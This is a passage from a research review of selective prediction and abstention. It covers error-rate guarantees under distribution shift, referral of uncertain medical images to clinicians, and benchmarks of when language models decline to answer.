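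The table shows the share of spectra the system could answer with that network when the right molecule must rank first, in the top 5, or in the top 20.

| Target error rate | First | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 7.7% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 15.0% | 42.5% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 28.1% | 64.9% |

The observed error rates were all below their targets, but a guarantee on the error rate can't make a weak classifier useful. It can only be used to identify the few answers that are safe. Here, a chemist would get more from a reliable shortlist than from a single name.

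Distance scores again performed poorly. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is random, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.98 for first-place answers with a simpler network, while the highest candidate probability scored 0.37.

The guarantee held even though the test molecules differ in structure from the training molecules. Jürgens and colleagues calibrated on one half of the test set and evaluated on the other, so both halves had the same kind of molecules. A shift between training and calibration lowers coverage but leaves the guarantee intact. A shift between calibration and use breaks it, but Jürgens and colleagues did not test this. The right molecule was also always among the candidates, whereas in practice it may be missing from the database, which is equivalent to an input from a new class.

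### Promised error rates under shift

Zhou and Wang tested that kind of shift by simulating six groups of inputs with different error rates and score distributions. They allowed each guarantee to fail in 10% of trials. In one version they mixed all the groups in calibration and testing, and in the other they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The table gives the share of trials in which the binomial bound's threshold exceeded its target.

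| Target error rate | Groups mixed | New groups | New groups, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

The last column shows a simple fix, which computes a threshold for each calibration group and uses the strictest. This keeps the error rate down by abstaining almost always. At the 10% target, coverage fell from 62% to 2%, partly because each group alone has few calibration points.

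On real data, the failures came from particular groups. One test used a detector of AI-generated images with a 20% target error rate and held out three of seven image generators. The error rate never exceeded the target when at most one of the three hardest generators was held out, but it did in 21% of runs when two were held out and in every run when all three were. In a test on machine sounds, nearly all the failures occurred when the new machines included valves. A designer who knows which groups are hard can therefore include them in the calibration set.

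Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied networks that detect cars in LiDAR scans. They chose a threshold in clear weather that should keep the share of wrong detections among those accepted below 10%, averaged over scans. The estimated share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. AUROC rose slightly, from 84% to 86%, so checking the ranking would not have revealed the increase. The change was in the wrong detections, which made up 42% of all detections in rain, compared with 33% in clear weather, and were spread more unevenly over the scans.

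After a change of dataset and network, AUROC rose from 75% to 91%, but the uncertainty values were generally lower on the new data. The old threshold therefore accepted about 25% of the wrong detections, up from 8%.

Consecutive scans show the same cars, so this evidence is weaker than the same number of independent scans would provide. When Patel and Jung counted each recorded drive or scene as one observation, only 5 of 240 outcomes were conclusive, and in all five the 10% limit held. To support a limit α with 95% confidence, a test needs about 3/α independent observations without an error, or about 300 recordings for a limit of 1%. Their two datasets had 150 and 45 recordings for validation.

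The guarantee also weakened on corrupted images in the FD-Shifts appendix, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that selective classifiers increasingly assign high confidence to wrong predictions as shifts grow more severe.

### Reweighting and retesting

A designer who knows how the inputs have changed can reweight the calibration data to match. Suppose rain makes up 10% of the calibration images but 50% of the images in use. Each rainy image then gets a weight of 5, and each clear image a weight of 0.56. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses such weights in a guarantee for covariate shift.

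Weighting makes the calibration sample less informative. 1,000 images with these weights provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require larger calibration samples, and that reducing the weights introduces bias. The weights must also be accurate, and in practice the designer has to estimate them. Weighting can't help with a new class, because the calibration set has no examples of it to reweight.

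Patel and Jung recommend instead labeling some data from the new setting and testing the existing threshold on it. This takes fewer labels than choosing a threshold from scratch, since there is only one rule to check. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers is below 5%, 59 independent accepted answers with no errors are enough.

### The work that abstention creates

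Every abstention refers a case to someone else, and each additional referral is less valuable as the threshold rises. The table shows this decline, calculated from ShiftGuard's test results with the 10,000 images referred in order from lowest MSP to highest.

| Images referred | Errors among them | Referrals per error |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 425 | 2.4 |
| Next 1,000 | 185 | 5.4 |
| Next 1,000 | 55 | 18 |
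| Next 2,000 | 35 | 57 |

If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the first two batches are worth referring and the others are not, even if the reviewers never make mistakes. (Clinicians do make them, which complicates referral in medicine.)

More labelled calibration data can reduce this workload. With 250 calibration images, the certified MSP rule in ShiftGuard referred 2,921 of the 10,000 test images for review, and with 1,000 it referred 1,520. Labelling another 750 images once would therefore avoid about 1,400 reviews per 10,000 inputs, as long as the input distribution stayed the same.

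Some systems have no person to whom they can pass rejected cases. When a car's detector rejects a correct detection of another vehicle, the route-planning software never receives that vehicle. In Patel and Jung's scan-by-scan tests, the transferred thresholds that met a 1% limit on wrong detections kept at most 29% of the correct ones. A few met the limit by accepting almost no detections, which would be useless on the road.

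### Unequal errors and unequal abstention

The average error rate on accepted inputs can meet its target even when the rate in a small group is much higher. If 90% of the accepted inputs come from a group with 3% errors and 10% from a group with 20%, the overall rate is 4.7%, which meets a 5% target.

Abstention can widen such gaps. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested it on five datasets in which a network can rely on a misleading cue. One task is to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It may then miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment.

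Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group did not always rise. It fell when the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% as coverage dropped from 100% to 50%, but accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

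Accuracy on the remaining cases can fall because the misleading cue makes the network confident when it is wrong. Suppose that, among 100 patients without tubes, it classifies 60 correctly with low confidence and 40 incorrectly, mostly with high confidence. A threshold that removes 30 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones leaves 30 of each, so accuracy drops from 60% to 50%. Raising the threshold further would lower accuracy even more.

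Jones and colleagues had more success with group DRO, a training method that aims for similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. When networks were trained this way, abstention improved accuracy in every group. The method requires group labels during training, which a hospital or company may not have.

Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, and Pugnana and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rejection was biased against the minority class. More frequent referral may help a group if a specialist sees its cases the same day, but may harm it if those cases wait in a long queue.

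The choice of score affects how much coverage differs between groups. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested vision-language models on pictures of land birds and waterbirds against matching or mismatched backgrounds. At 80% coverage, using the difference between the top two logits produced coverage gaps between groups 2.5 to 5.5 times as large as using the maximum logit did. Swapping the background behind the same bird changed the score. But using the maximum logit led to more errors overall.

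The conflict remains when the error limit applies to each group separately. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that keeps every group's error rate within the same limit. A group on which the model makes more errors then gets fewer answers, and the paper advises monitoring how often each group gets an answer as well as how often the answers are wrong.

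## Medical images: referring uncertain cases to a clinician

A system that abstains on a medical image usually passes it to a clinician, who may also misread it. The value of abstaining therefore depends on both the classifier's error rate and the clinician's, but most research has measured only the classifier's.

### Nine scores on six medical datasets

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on images of colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal organs, lungs, breasts and retinas. The scores included MSP, Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet and ensembles of three networks. None of the others consistently beat MSP. They retested most of the scores, omitting those that needed too much computation, on two other network designs and got the same result. Ensembles were more accurate than single networks, but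 their confidence scores were not consistently better at separating errors from correct predictions.

The AUROC for detecting errors exceeded 75% on every dataset. But at thresholds that rejected 20% of correct predictions, the systems still accepted a large share of the incorrect ones on most datasets.

### Calibration and ranking on Pap smears

A score is well calibrated if predictions with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

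Bernhardt and colleagues show with a simulation that calibration is a poor guide to how well a model's confidence ranks its predictions. Two models make identical predictions, whose chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first model's confidence equals the true chance. The second model's confidence is 0.9 plus a tenth of the true chance, so a prediction with a 30% chance of being right gets a confidence of 0.93. The calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45, but both models have an AUROC of 82% because they rank the predictions identically. A clinic using Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 would never refer anyone with the second model, because its confidence is never below 0.9. If the clinic instead referred the least confident fifth of cases, it would refer the same patients with either model.

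Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, found a case in which ranking improved while calibration got worse. They trained two small transformers to label 917 images of single cervical cells as normal or abnormal, then compared the better one with an ensemble of both. The counts combine the test images from five rounds of cross-validation.

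| | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| AURC, multiplied by 1,000 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Error rate with no referrals | 3.38% | 2.73% |
| Referrals needed to leave no errors | 81.7% | 27.2% |
| Abnormal cells called normal | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells called abnormal | 21 | 11 |

Albzour and Lam explain that averaging two networks pulls confidence towards the middle of the range, which worsens calibration but also lowers confidence in errors that only one network makes confidently. Both networks were already underconfident and had been trained with label smoothing, which can make confidence less useful for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. The ensemble may therefore have fixed a problem that a differently trained network would not have had.

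The ensemble missed more abnormal cells, which is the more serious mistake in screening. But all 25 of its errors were among the 27.2% of images it was least confident about. A laboratory that referred those images to a specialist would have referred all 14 missed cells, so the extra misses matter only if it refers fewer images.

The contrast between 81.7% and 27.2% is fragile because a single confident error can determine either figure. Both figures also come from looking at the test labels, and Albzour and Lam warn against treating the result as a clinically validated threshold. Nearly three-quarters of their images show abnormal cells, while most slides in a screening programme are normal.

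### New hospitals and new kinds of lesion

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) extended the comparison to shifted images. The table gives the AURC of MSP in per cent.

| Task | Same source as training | Other hospital or laboratory batch | Unseen varieties of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
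| Lung nodules | 6.7 | – | 12.1 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 32.4 | – |

The skin classifier, which labelled lesions "benign" or "malignant", was almost always right on types it had seen in training, even in images from another hospital. On unseen types, its average error rate was close to 50%. Some of the new benign lesions had the rough skin and irregular shapes of the malignant ones in the training data. Abstaining with the best of the nine scores lowered the average error rate only to 45.5%, which is still too high for the classifier to be reliable on these lesions.

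No score beat MSP on every test, though MSP averaged over dropout passes did best overall. Performance also varied by hospital. DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence was the best score for skin images from a New York cancer centre but did poorly on images from a Barcelona hospital. *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift* reports similar failures in screening for diabetic eye disease, even with Bayesian networks.

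### Can a heatmap reveal errors at a new hospital?

Many medical systems show a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the output. A clinician might reasonably distrust a diagnosis of lung disease if the heatmap highlights the patient's shoulder. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether such maps help detect errors that the classifier's confidence misses.

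They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network looked for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, and flagged a finding when its probability passed a threshold set on NIH data. The study compared three signals for judging whether a flag was right:

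- The margin is the distance between the network's output and the threshold, and serves as the confidence score.
- Mirror agreement is high when the network gives similar probabilities for an X-ray and its mirror image.
- Enrichment is the share of the heatmap's total intensity that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If 80% of the intensity falls on a chest that fills half the image, enrichment is 1.6.

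The table gives results for the convolutional network. The middle rows are AUROCs, in per cent, for separating right from wrong flags.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test X-rays | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Patients | 6,161 | 700 | 3,000 (assumed) |
| Wrong flags | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Margin | 64.6 | 60.7 | 68.5 |
| Mirror agreement | 54.9 | 61.6 | 48.9 |
| Enrichment | 48.4 | 48.7 | 61.8 |
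| Margin and agreement | 64.6 | 62.5 | 66.9 |
| All three | 64.8 | 61.6 | 64.6 |
| Change in AURC (× 1,000) from adding enrichment | −0.9 | +2.2 | +12.8 |

Enrichment detected errors no better than chance at two of the three sites. In Hanoi it was informative, but adding it to the other two signals made error detection worse, raising AURC from 0.415 to 0.427. The combination's weights were fitted on NIH patients, among whom flags with heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so it scored such flags as less reliable. In Hanoi, such flags were less often wrong. Refitting the weights on Hanoi data corrected the mismatch but gave no clear improvement.

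The reversal probably reflects which findings the network flagged at each site and how often it was wrong about each finding, since enrichment was close to chance within individual findings. With the transformer, adding enrichment changed AUROC by less than half a point at every site. Chapagai and colleagues rule out a gain above 1.1 points for either network when the detector's weights come from the training hospital. Their explanation is that a confident false alarm, like a correct flag, is usually based on something in the chest.

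The margin was the most reliable signal, but it was still only modestly reliable. In Hanoi, the convolutional network raised 1,160 flags, of which 656 were wrong. If a radiologist checked the 580 flags with the smallest margins, about 412 of them would turn out to be wrong. About 244 of the 580 unchecked flags (42%) would also be wrong, an error rate far too high for unreviewed diagnoses.

The network's thresholds for flagging findings transferred worse than its ranking of patients. It flagged 42% of true cases of fluid in the lungs (oedema) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford (its sensitivity), although its AUROC for ranking Stanford patients by oedema was still 83%. A policy that referred only doubtful flags would have missed nearly all the Stanford patients with oedema, because the network did not flag them. Across all findings, the share of unflagged findings that were present rose from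 3.4% at NIH to 11.3% at Stanford, where the findings were also more common.

Chapagai and colleagues conclude that hospitals should base monitoring on confidence instead of saliency, and reset thresholds using local cases before use. They did not test how radiologists would use the heatmaps. The NIH labels were extracted automatically from reports, so some of the flags counted as wrong there were probably right.

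### When the clinician is also unsure

Chow's rule assigns every abstention the same loss, c. If an error has a loss of 1 and the clinician can be wrong, the expected loss from a referral is c for the clinician's time plus the clinician's chance of error. The system should refer a case when its own chance of error is greater than that sum.

Suppose a reading costs 0.02. The chances of error below are invented.

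| | AI's chance of error | Clinician's chance of error | Cost of referring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Refer |
| Patient 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 | Use the AI's answer |

A threshold on the AI's confidence wrongly refers patient 2 before patient 1. Detector benchmarks such as OpenOOD and FD-Shifts would not reveal this mistake, because they record the classifier's answers but not a clinician's answers to the same cases. Even a score that detects the AI's errors with a perfect AUROC could refer cases that the clinician also gets wrong.

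Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, include the clinician in the rule. Their system, CoDoC, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and learns which of its scores should lead to a referral:

1. It takes a set of past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis.
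2. It estimates how the AI's scores are distributed in four groups: patients with and without the disease, each divided by whether the clinician was right.
3. For each score, it calculates how much sensitivity and specificity would change if the clinician decided instead of the AI. (Specificity is the share of healthy patients correctly cleared.) A weight sets how much of one to give up for the other.
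4. It refers new cases at the scores where the clinician comes out ahead.

For example, 100 women might have scores just high enough for the AI to recall them all for further tests. If ten have cancer, and radiologists would recall nine of those ten and 20 of the other 90, referring the women to radiologists would miss one cancer and avoid 70 false alarms. Referral is then better if the hospital considers a missed cancer as bad as 20 false alarms. At a higher score, 60 of 100 women might have cancer, and radiologists might miss ten of them while avoiding 30 false alarms. The AI should decide in those cases, because the ten missed cancers would outweigh the 30 false alarms avoided.

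Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past breast-screening and tuberculosis cases. Each cell gives sensitivity and then specificity, in per cent.

| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, usually two readers | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis, AI system 3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
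| Tuberculosis, AI system 5 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

In the UK test, CoDoC cut human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper also reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about a fifth.

In the US test, the AI was worse than the radiologists on both measures, yet the combination beat the radiologists. A weak classifier can therefore still help if its errors and the clinician's fall on different patients. (The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivities are imprecise.)

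On the tuberculosis data, CoDoC clearly improved three of five commercial systems but not the two strongest. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted very flexible referral rules for those two directly to the test data and still found almost no gain. Radiologists were no better than these two systems in any range of scores wide enough to matter, so referring cases to them would not have helped, even with an excellent ranking of the AI's uncertainty.

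CoDoC's only input is the AI's score, so it relies on the clinician's average performance across all patients with that score and cannot identify which of those patients a particular radiologist will find difficult. Its rule still improved sensitivity or specificity for every UK reader whose opinions were not used to train it. At a new US site, it needed local cases with known diagnoses, but 40 were enough for some improvement.

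Whether the AI or the physician reads the image first can also matter. Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, studied the detection of a severe lung condition on chest X-rays. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI read first and referred uncertain cases to a physician, and 82.4% when the physician read first and consulted the AI. The AI alone reached 84.7% and the physician alone 80.8%, though the confidence intervals overlap.

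### How clinicians respond to an abstention

Both of these studies simulated referral by combining answers that clinicians and AI had given separately. This method assumes that a clinician who receives a referred case will treat it as if no AI were involved. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the CoDoC research as purely theoretical, with no trial in a clinic.

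In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians. Each reviewed nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. After three cases without AI, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

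| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The difference between 62% and 55% accuracy was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that an abstention didn't indicate whether the condition was present or absent. They may also have concentrated on the conditions for which they could still see a prediction. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue could also have contributed.

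Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used an AI decision tool in practice, but by only 2 among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians, so experience with AI tools may not fully explain the difference. If the effect is real, a referral rule built on clinicians' unaided accuracy will refer too many cases. The designer would need to measure how clinicians perform after seeing the abstention message.

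### Evidence from breast screening

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports the results of a policy tested by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands. The AI estimates cancer risk and, separately, its uncertainty about that estimate. When the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides between "normal" and "recall". Two radiologists read the remaining examinations. The researchers set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half.

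The AI decided 38% of the cases. The policy detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under standard double reading, and recalled almost the same number of women. The AI's AUROC for detecting cancer was 96% when it was certain and 87% when it was not. Cancer was about equally common in the certain and uncertain cases, so the uncertainty measure identified difficult images, not simply high-risk women. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to need a human reading.

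A prospective trial in Spain used a simpler rule, in which the AI could decide alone only that an examination was normal. The trial included 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024, and every mammogram went through both standard double reading and the AI strategy. Under the AI strategy, two radiologists with AI support read every examination that the system did not class as low risk. These made up 36% of the total, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a summary by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the system. The strategy also found more cancers than standard reading, according to *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

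The trial is much better evidence than a simulation, because radiologists read the referred cases knowing what the AI had found. But it introduced the referral rule and AI support on referred cases together, and the support may explain more of the additional cancers detected than the rule does.

The paired design also makes it hard to compare interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Once either strategy catches a cancer, that cancer can't become an interval cancer for the other. A randomised trial can make the comparison, and AuntMinnie cites a 2026 Swedish study in which AI-supported screening led to fewer interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* cites estimates that 20–30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram. Double reading misses those cancers, so a policy that only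 matches double reading will still miss some visible cancers.

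## Language models that decline to answer

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, computing softmax values for its whole vocabulary at each step. It can therefore word the same answer in many ways. The probability that a classifier would give to a single class is split among wordings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so each wording can have a low probability even if the model nearly always names the same city.

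It is also harder to say which inputs are OOD, because a model pretrained on much of the public web may have seen text like almost any input. Researchers usually define OOD relative to a smaller dataset used for fine-tuning, or drop the term and ask whether a question can be answered. They often use another language model to judge whether each answer is right, and its mistakes affect the measured error rate.

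A system can decline to answer by withholding any answer whose score is below a threshold, as in the image studies, or its model can be trained to write "I don't know". With a score, the designer can trace a whole risk-coverage curve by moving the threshold. A model trained to decline has one coverage and one selective risk on a given set of questions, and the designer can change them only indirectly, for example by rewording the prompt.

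### Two early studies of shifted text

Language-model researchers first studied abstention based on a score separate from the model's answer. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on questions from the SQuAD dataset, which it answered by selecting a span of words from a passage. Half the test questions also came from SQuAD, and the other half came from a dataset new to the system, such as one of trivia or news questions.

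The simplest score was the probability of the most likely span, the equivalent of MSP. It worked well on SQuAD but was too high on the other questions. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a random forest to predict whether the model's answer was right. Its inputs were the passage length, the answer length and the five highest span probabilities. They trained one version on SQuAD questions alone and another on an equal mix of SQuAD and a third dataset.

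The table gives the largest share of questions each system could answer at a required accuracy, with the threshold chosen on the test data.

| Score | At 80% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top span probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Top probability averaged over 30 dropout passes | 57.5% | 29.6% |
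| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The error predictor achieved more than two-thirds of its gain at 80% accuracy without any OOD data. Dropout did slightly better but needed 30 times the computation. Kamath and colleagues argue against rejecting every OOD question, because the model answers many of them correctly.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) studied models that write summaries and translations. Its baseline score was perplexity, which is higher when the model is less confident. Perplexity is calculated by averaging the negative logarithms of the output tokens' probabilities and taking the exponential of that average. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 have an average negative logarithm of 0.40, which gives a perplexity of 1.5.

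One OOD score for language models starts with the average of the vectors that the model computes for each token in the input or the output. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the training examples, minus its distance to a large, general collection of text. This relative Mahalanobis distance is low when a text is closer to the training domain than to text in general.

The table shows AUROC, in per cent, for OOD detection using the distance computed from the output. The summarisation model was trained on BBC articles and the translation model on a standard English–French dataset.

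| OOD text | Perplexity | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4 | 95.8 |
| Summaries of casual dialogues | 85.1 | 99.8 |
| Translations of the Koran | 65.7 | 93.9 |
| Translations of IT documents | 34.3 | 95.1 |
| Translations of legal texts | 39.2 | 35.5 |

The summariser tended to have lower perplexity on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC articles. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". This stock phrase is easy to predict, so it probably has low perplexity despite being useless as a summary. Both scores failed on legal texts, which share much of their vocabulary with the training data.

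Ren and colleagues found that perplexity worked reasonably well for deciding which outputs to keep when inputs were familiar, but combining it with the OOD score worked much better when inputs were shifted.

### Scores for a generated answer

Most current scores are of four kinds:

- Token probability averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, as perplexity does, and costs almost nothing to compute. In a multiple-choice test the model only has to output an option, so MSP applies directly, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) describes it as a strong baseline.
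- Stated confidence is a number, such as 85 out of 100, that the model outputs when the prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right.
- Semantic entropy measures agreement between samples. The system generates several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
- A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. A correctness probe learns from questions labelled by whether the model answered them correctly.

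Suppose a model generates ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" If seven name Canberra and three name Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.61, however the answers are worded. If all ten name Sydney, the entropy is zero, which indicates maximum confidence even though the answer is wrong.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe on four small models. The table gives AUROC (in per cent) for detecting wrong answers to trivia questions.

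| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.4 | 88.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 82.3 | 75.0 |

Which score works better depends on the model. Many of Qwen's answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of about zero, so no threshold on it could separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Softmax values that round to 1 cause the same problem. The probe gave these answers a range of scores. Combining the probe's score with semantic entropy or token probability generally improved both AUROC and excess AURC on three sets of questions. The main exception was the combination with semantic entropy on the hardest set, which was medical.

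The difference matters most when the required error rate is low. On biomedical questions, Ministral's error rate stayed above 15% with every entropy-based score unless the system answered very few questions. Adding the probe lowered this minimum. Phillips and colleagues set each threshold where the observed error rate on calibration data met the target, without a safety margin. Zhou and Wang showed that this procedure often misses the target on new data, but systems with the probe used it too and stayed much closer to their targets.

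Scores can also fail when the questions are too hard for the model. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 77% on one set of questions. On questions the model almost always got wrong, its AUROC was 54% and that of stated confidence was 47%, neither clearly different from chance.

### AbstentionBench

A model should also decline when nobody could give a definite answer. Kamath and colleagues distinguish these unanswerable questions from questions that a particular model would get wrong. This resembles the distinction between the outlier label and the failure label.

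*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing answerable questions and more than 35,000 unanswerable ones, which it groups into six kinds. The dog example below is adapted from the paper, and the others are invented.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Is there life in other galaxies? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
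| Stale | Who won last night's match? |
| Subjective | Which city is the best to live in? |
| Underspecified context | A vet prescribed 5 mg per kg for my dog. How much should I give? (No weight given.) |
| Underspecified intent | How far away is Springfield? |

A response counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by expressing doubt or pointing out what is missing. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions, the gaps between models would look smaller than they are.

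The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing patient details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average recall.

### The effect of reasoning training

Reasoning models learn to write out long chains of steps before they answer, usually through training that rewards correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary versions they came from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, where the training had made answers to solvable problems more accurate. Label smoothing had a similar effect on image classifiers.

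The researchers made some of the unanswerable mathematics questions by deleting the information before the final question. Reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that the internal states of reasoning models reflect whether a problem is solvable, even when the models do not abstain. A probe of those states might therefore catch some of these failures.

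A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision. Prompting therefore gives the designer some control, though much less than a threshold does.

Later studies support the finding about reasoning. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested pairs of reasoning and ordinary models from six families. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the opposite was true of the ordinary models. On unanswerable questions, the first quarter of the reasoning was enough to identify the missing information, so most of the rest may have been unnecessary.

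Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four reasoning models with a reward that penalises further reasoning after that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer. But the training questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable, came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions. As with outlier exposure, the gain may be smaller on other kinds of unanswerable question.

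The study also reports that people abstained more accurately than the reasoning models. The test setup favoured the people, who had seen examples and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free text.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a similar effect when models planned actions for robots, with GPT 5.4 abstaining less when it was given more reasoning effort. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when an instruction mentioned an object that was not there and 2.6% when it was unclear which object the instruction referred to.

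### Models released in 2026

Newer models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question had four possible answers and an option to abstain. One version of the questions included the right answer, and the other replaced it with another wrong answer.

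The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, gives the approximate accuracy among answered questions when the right option was present.

| Model | Abstained, right option present | Abstained, right option removed | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
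| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
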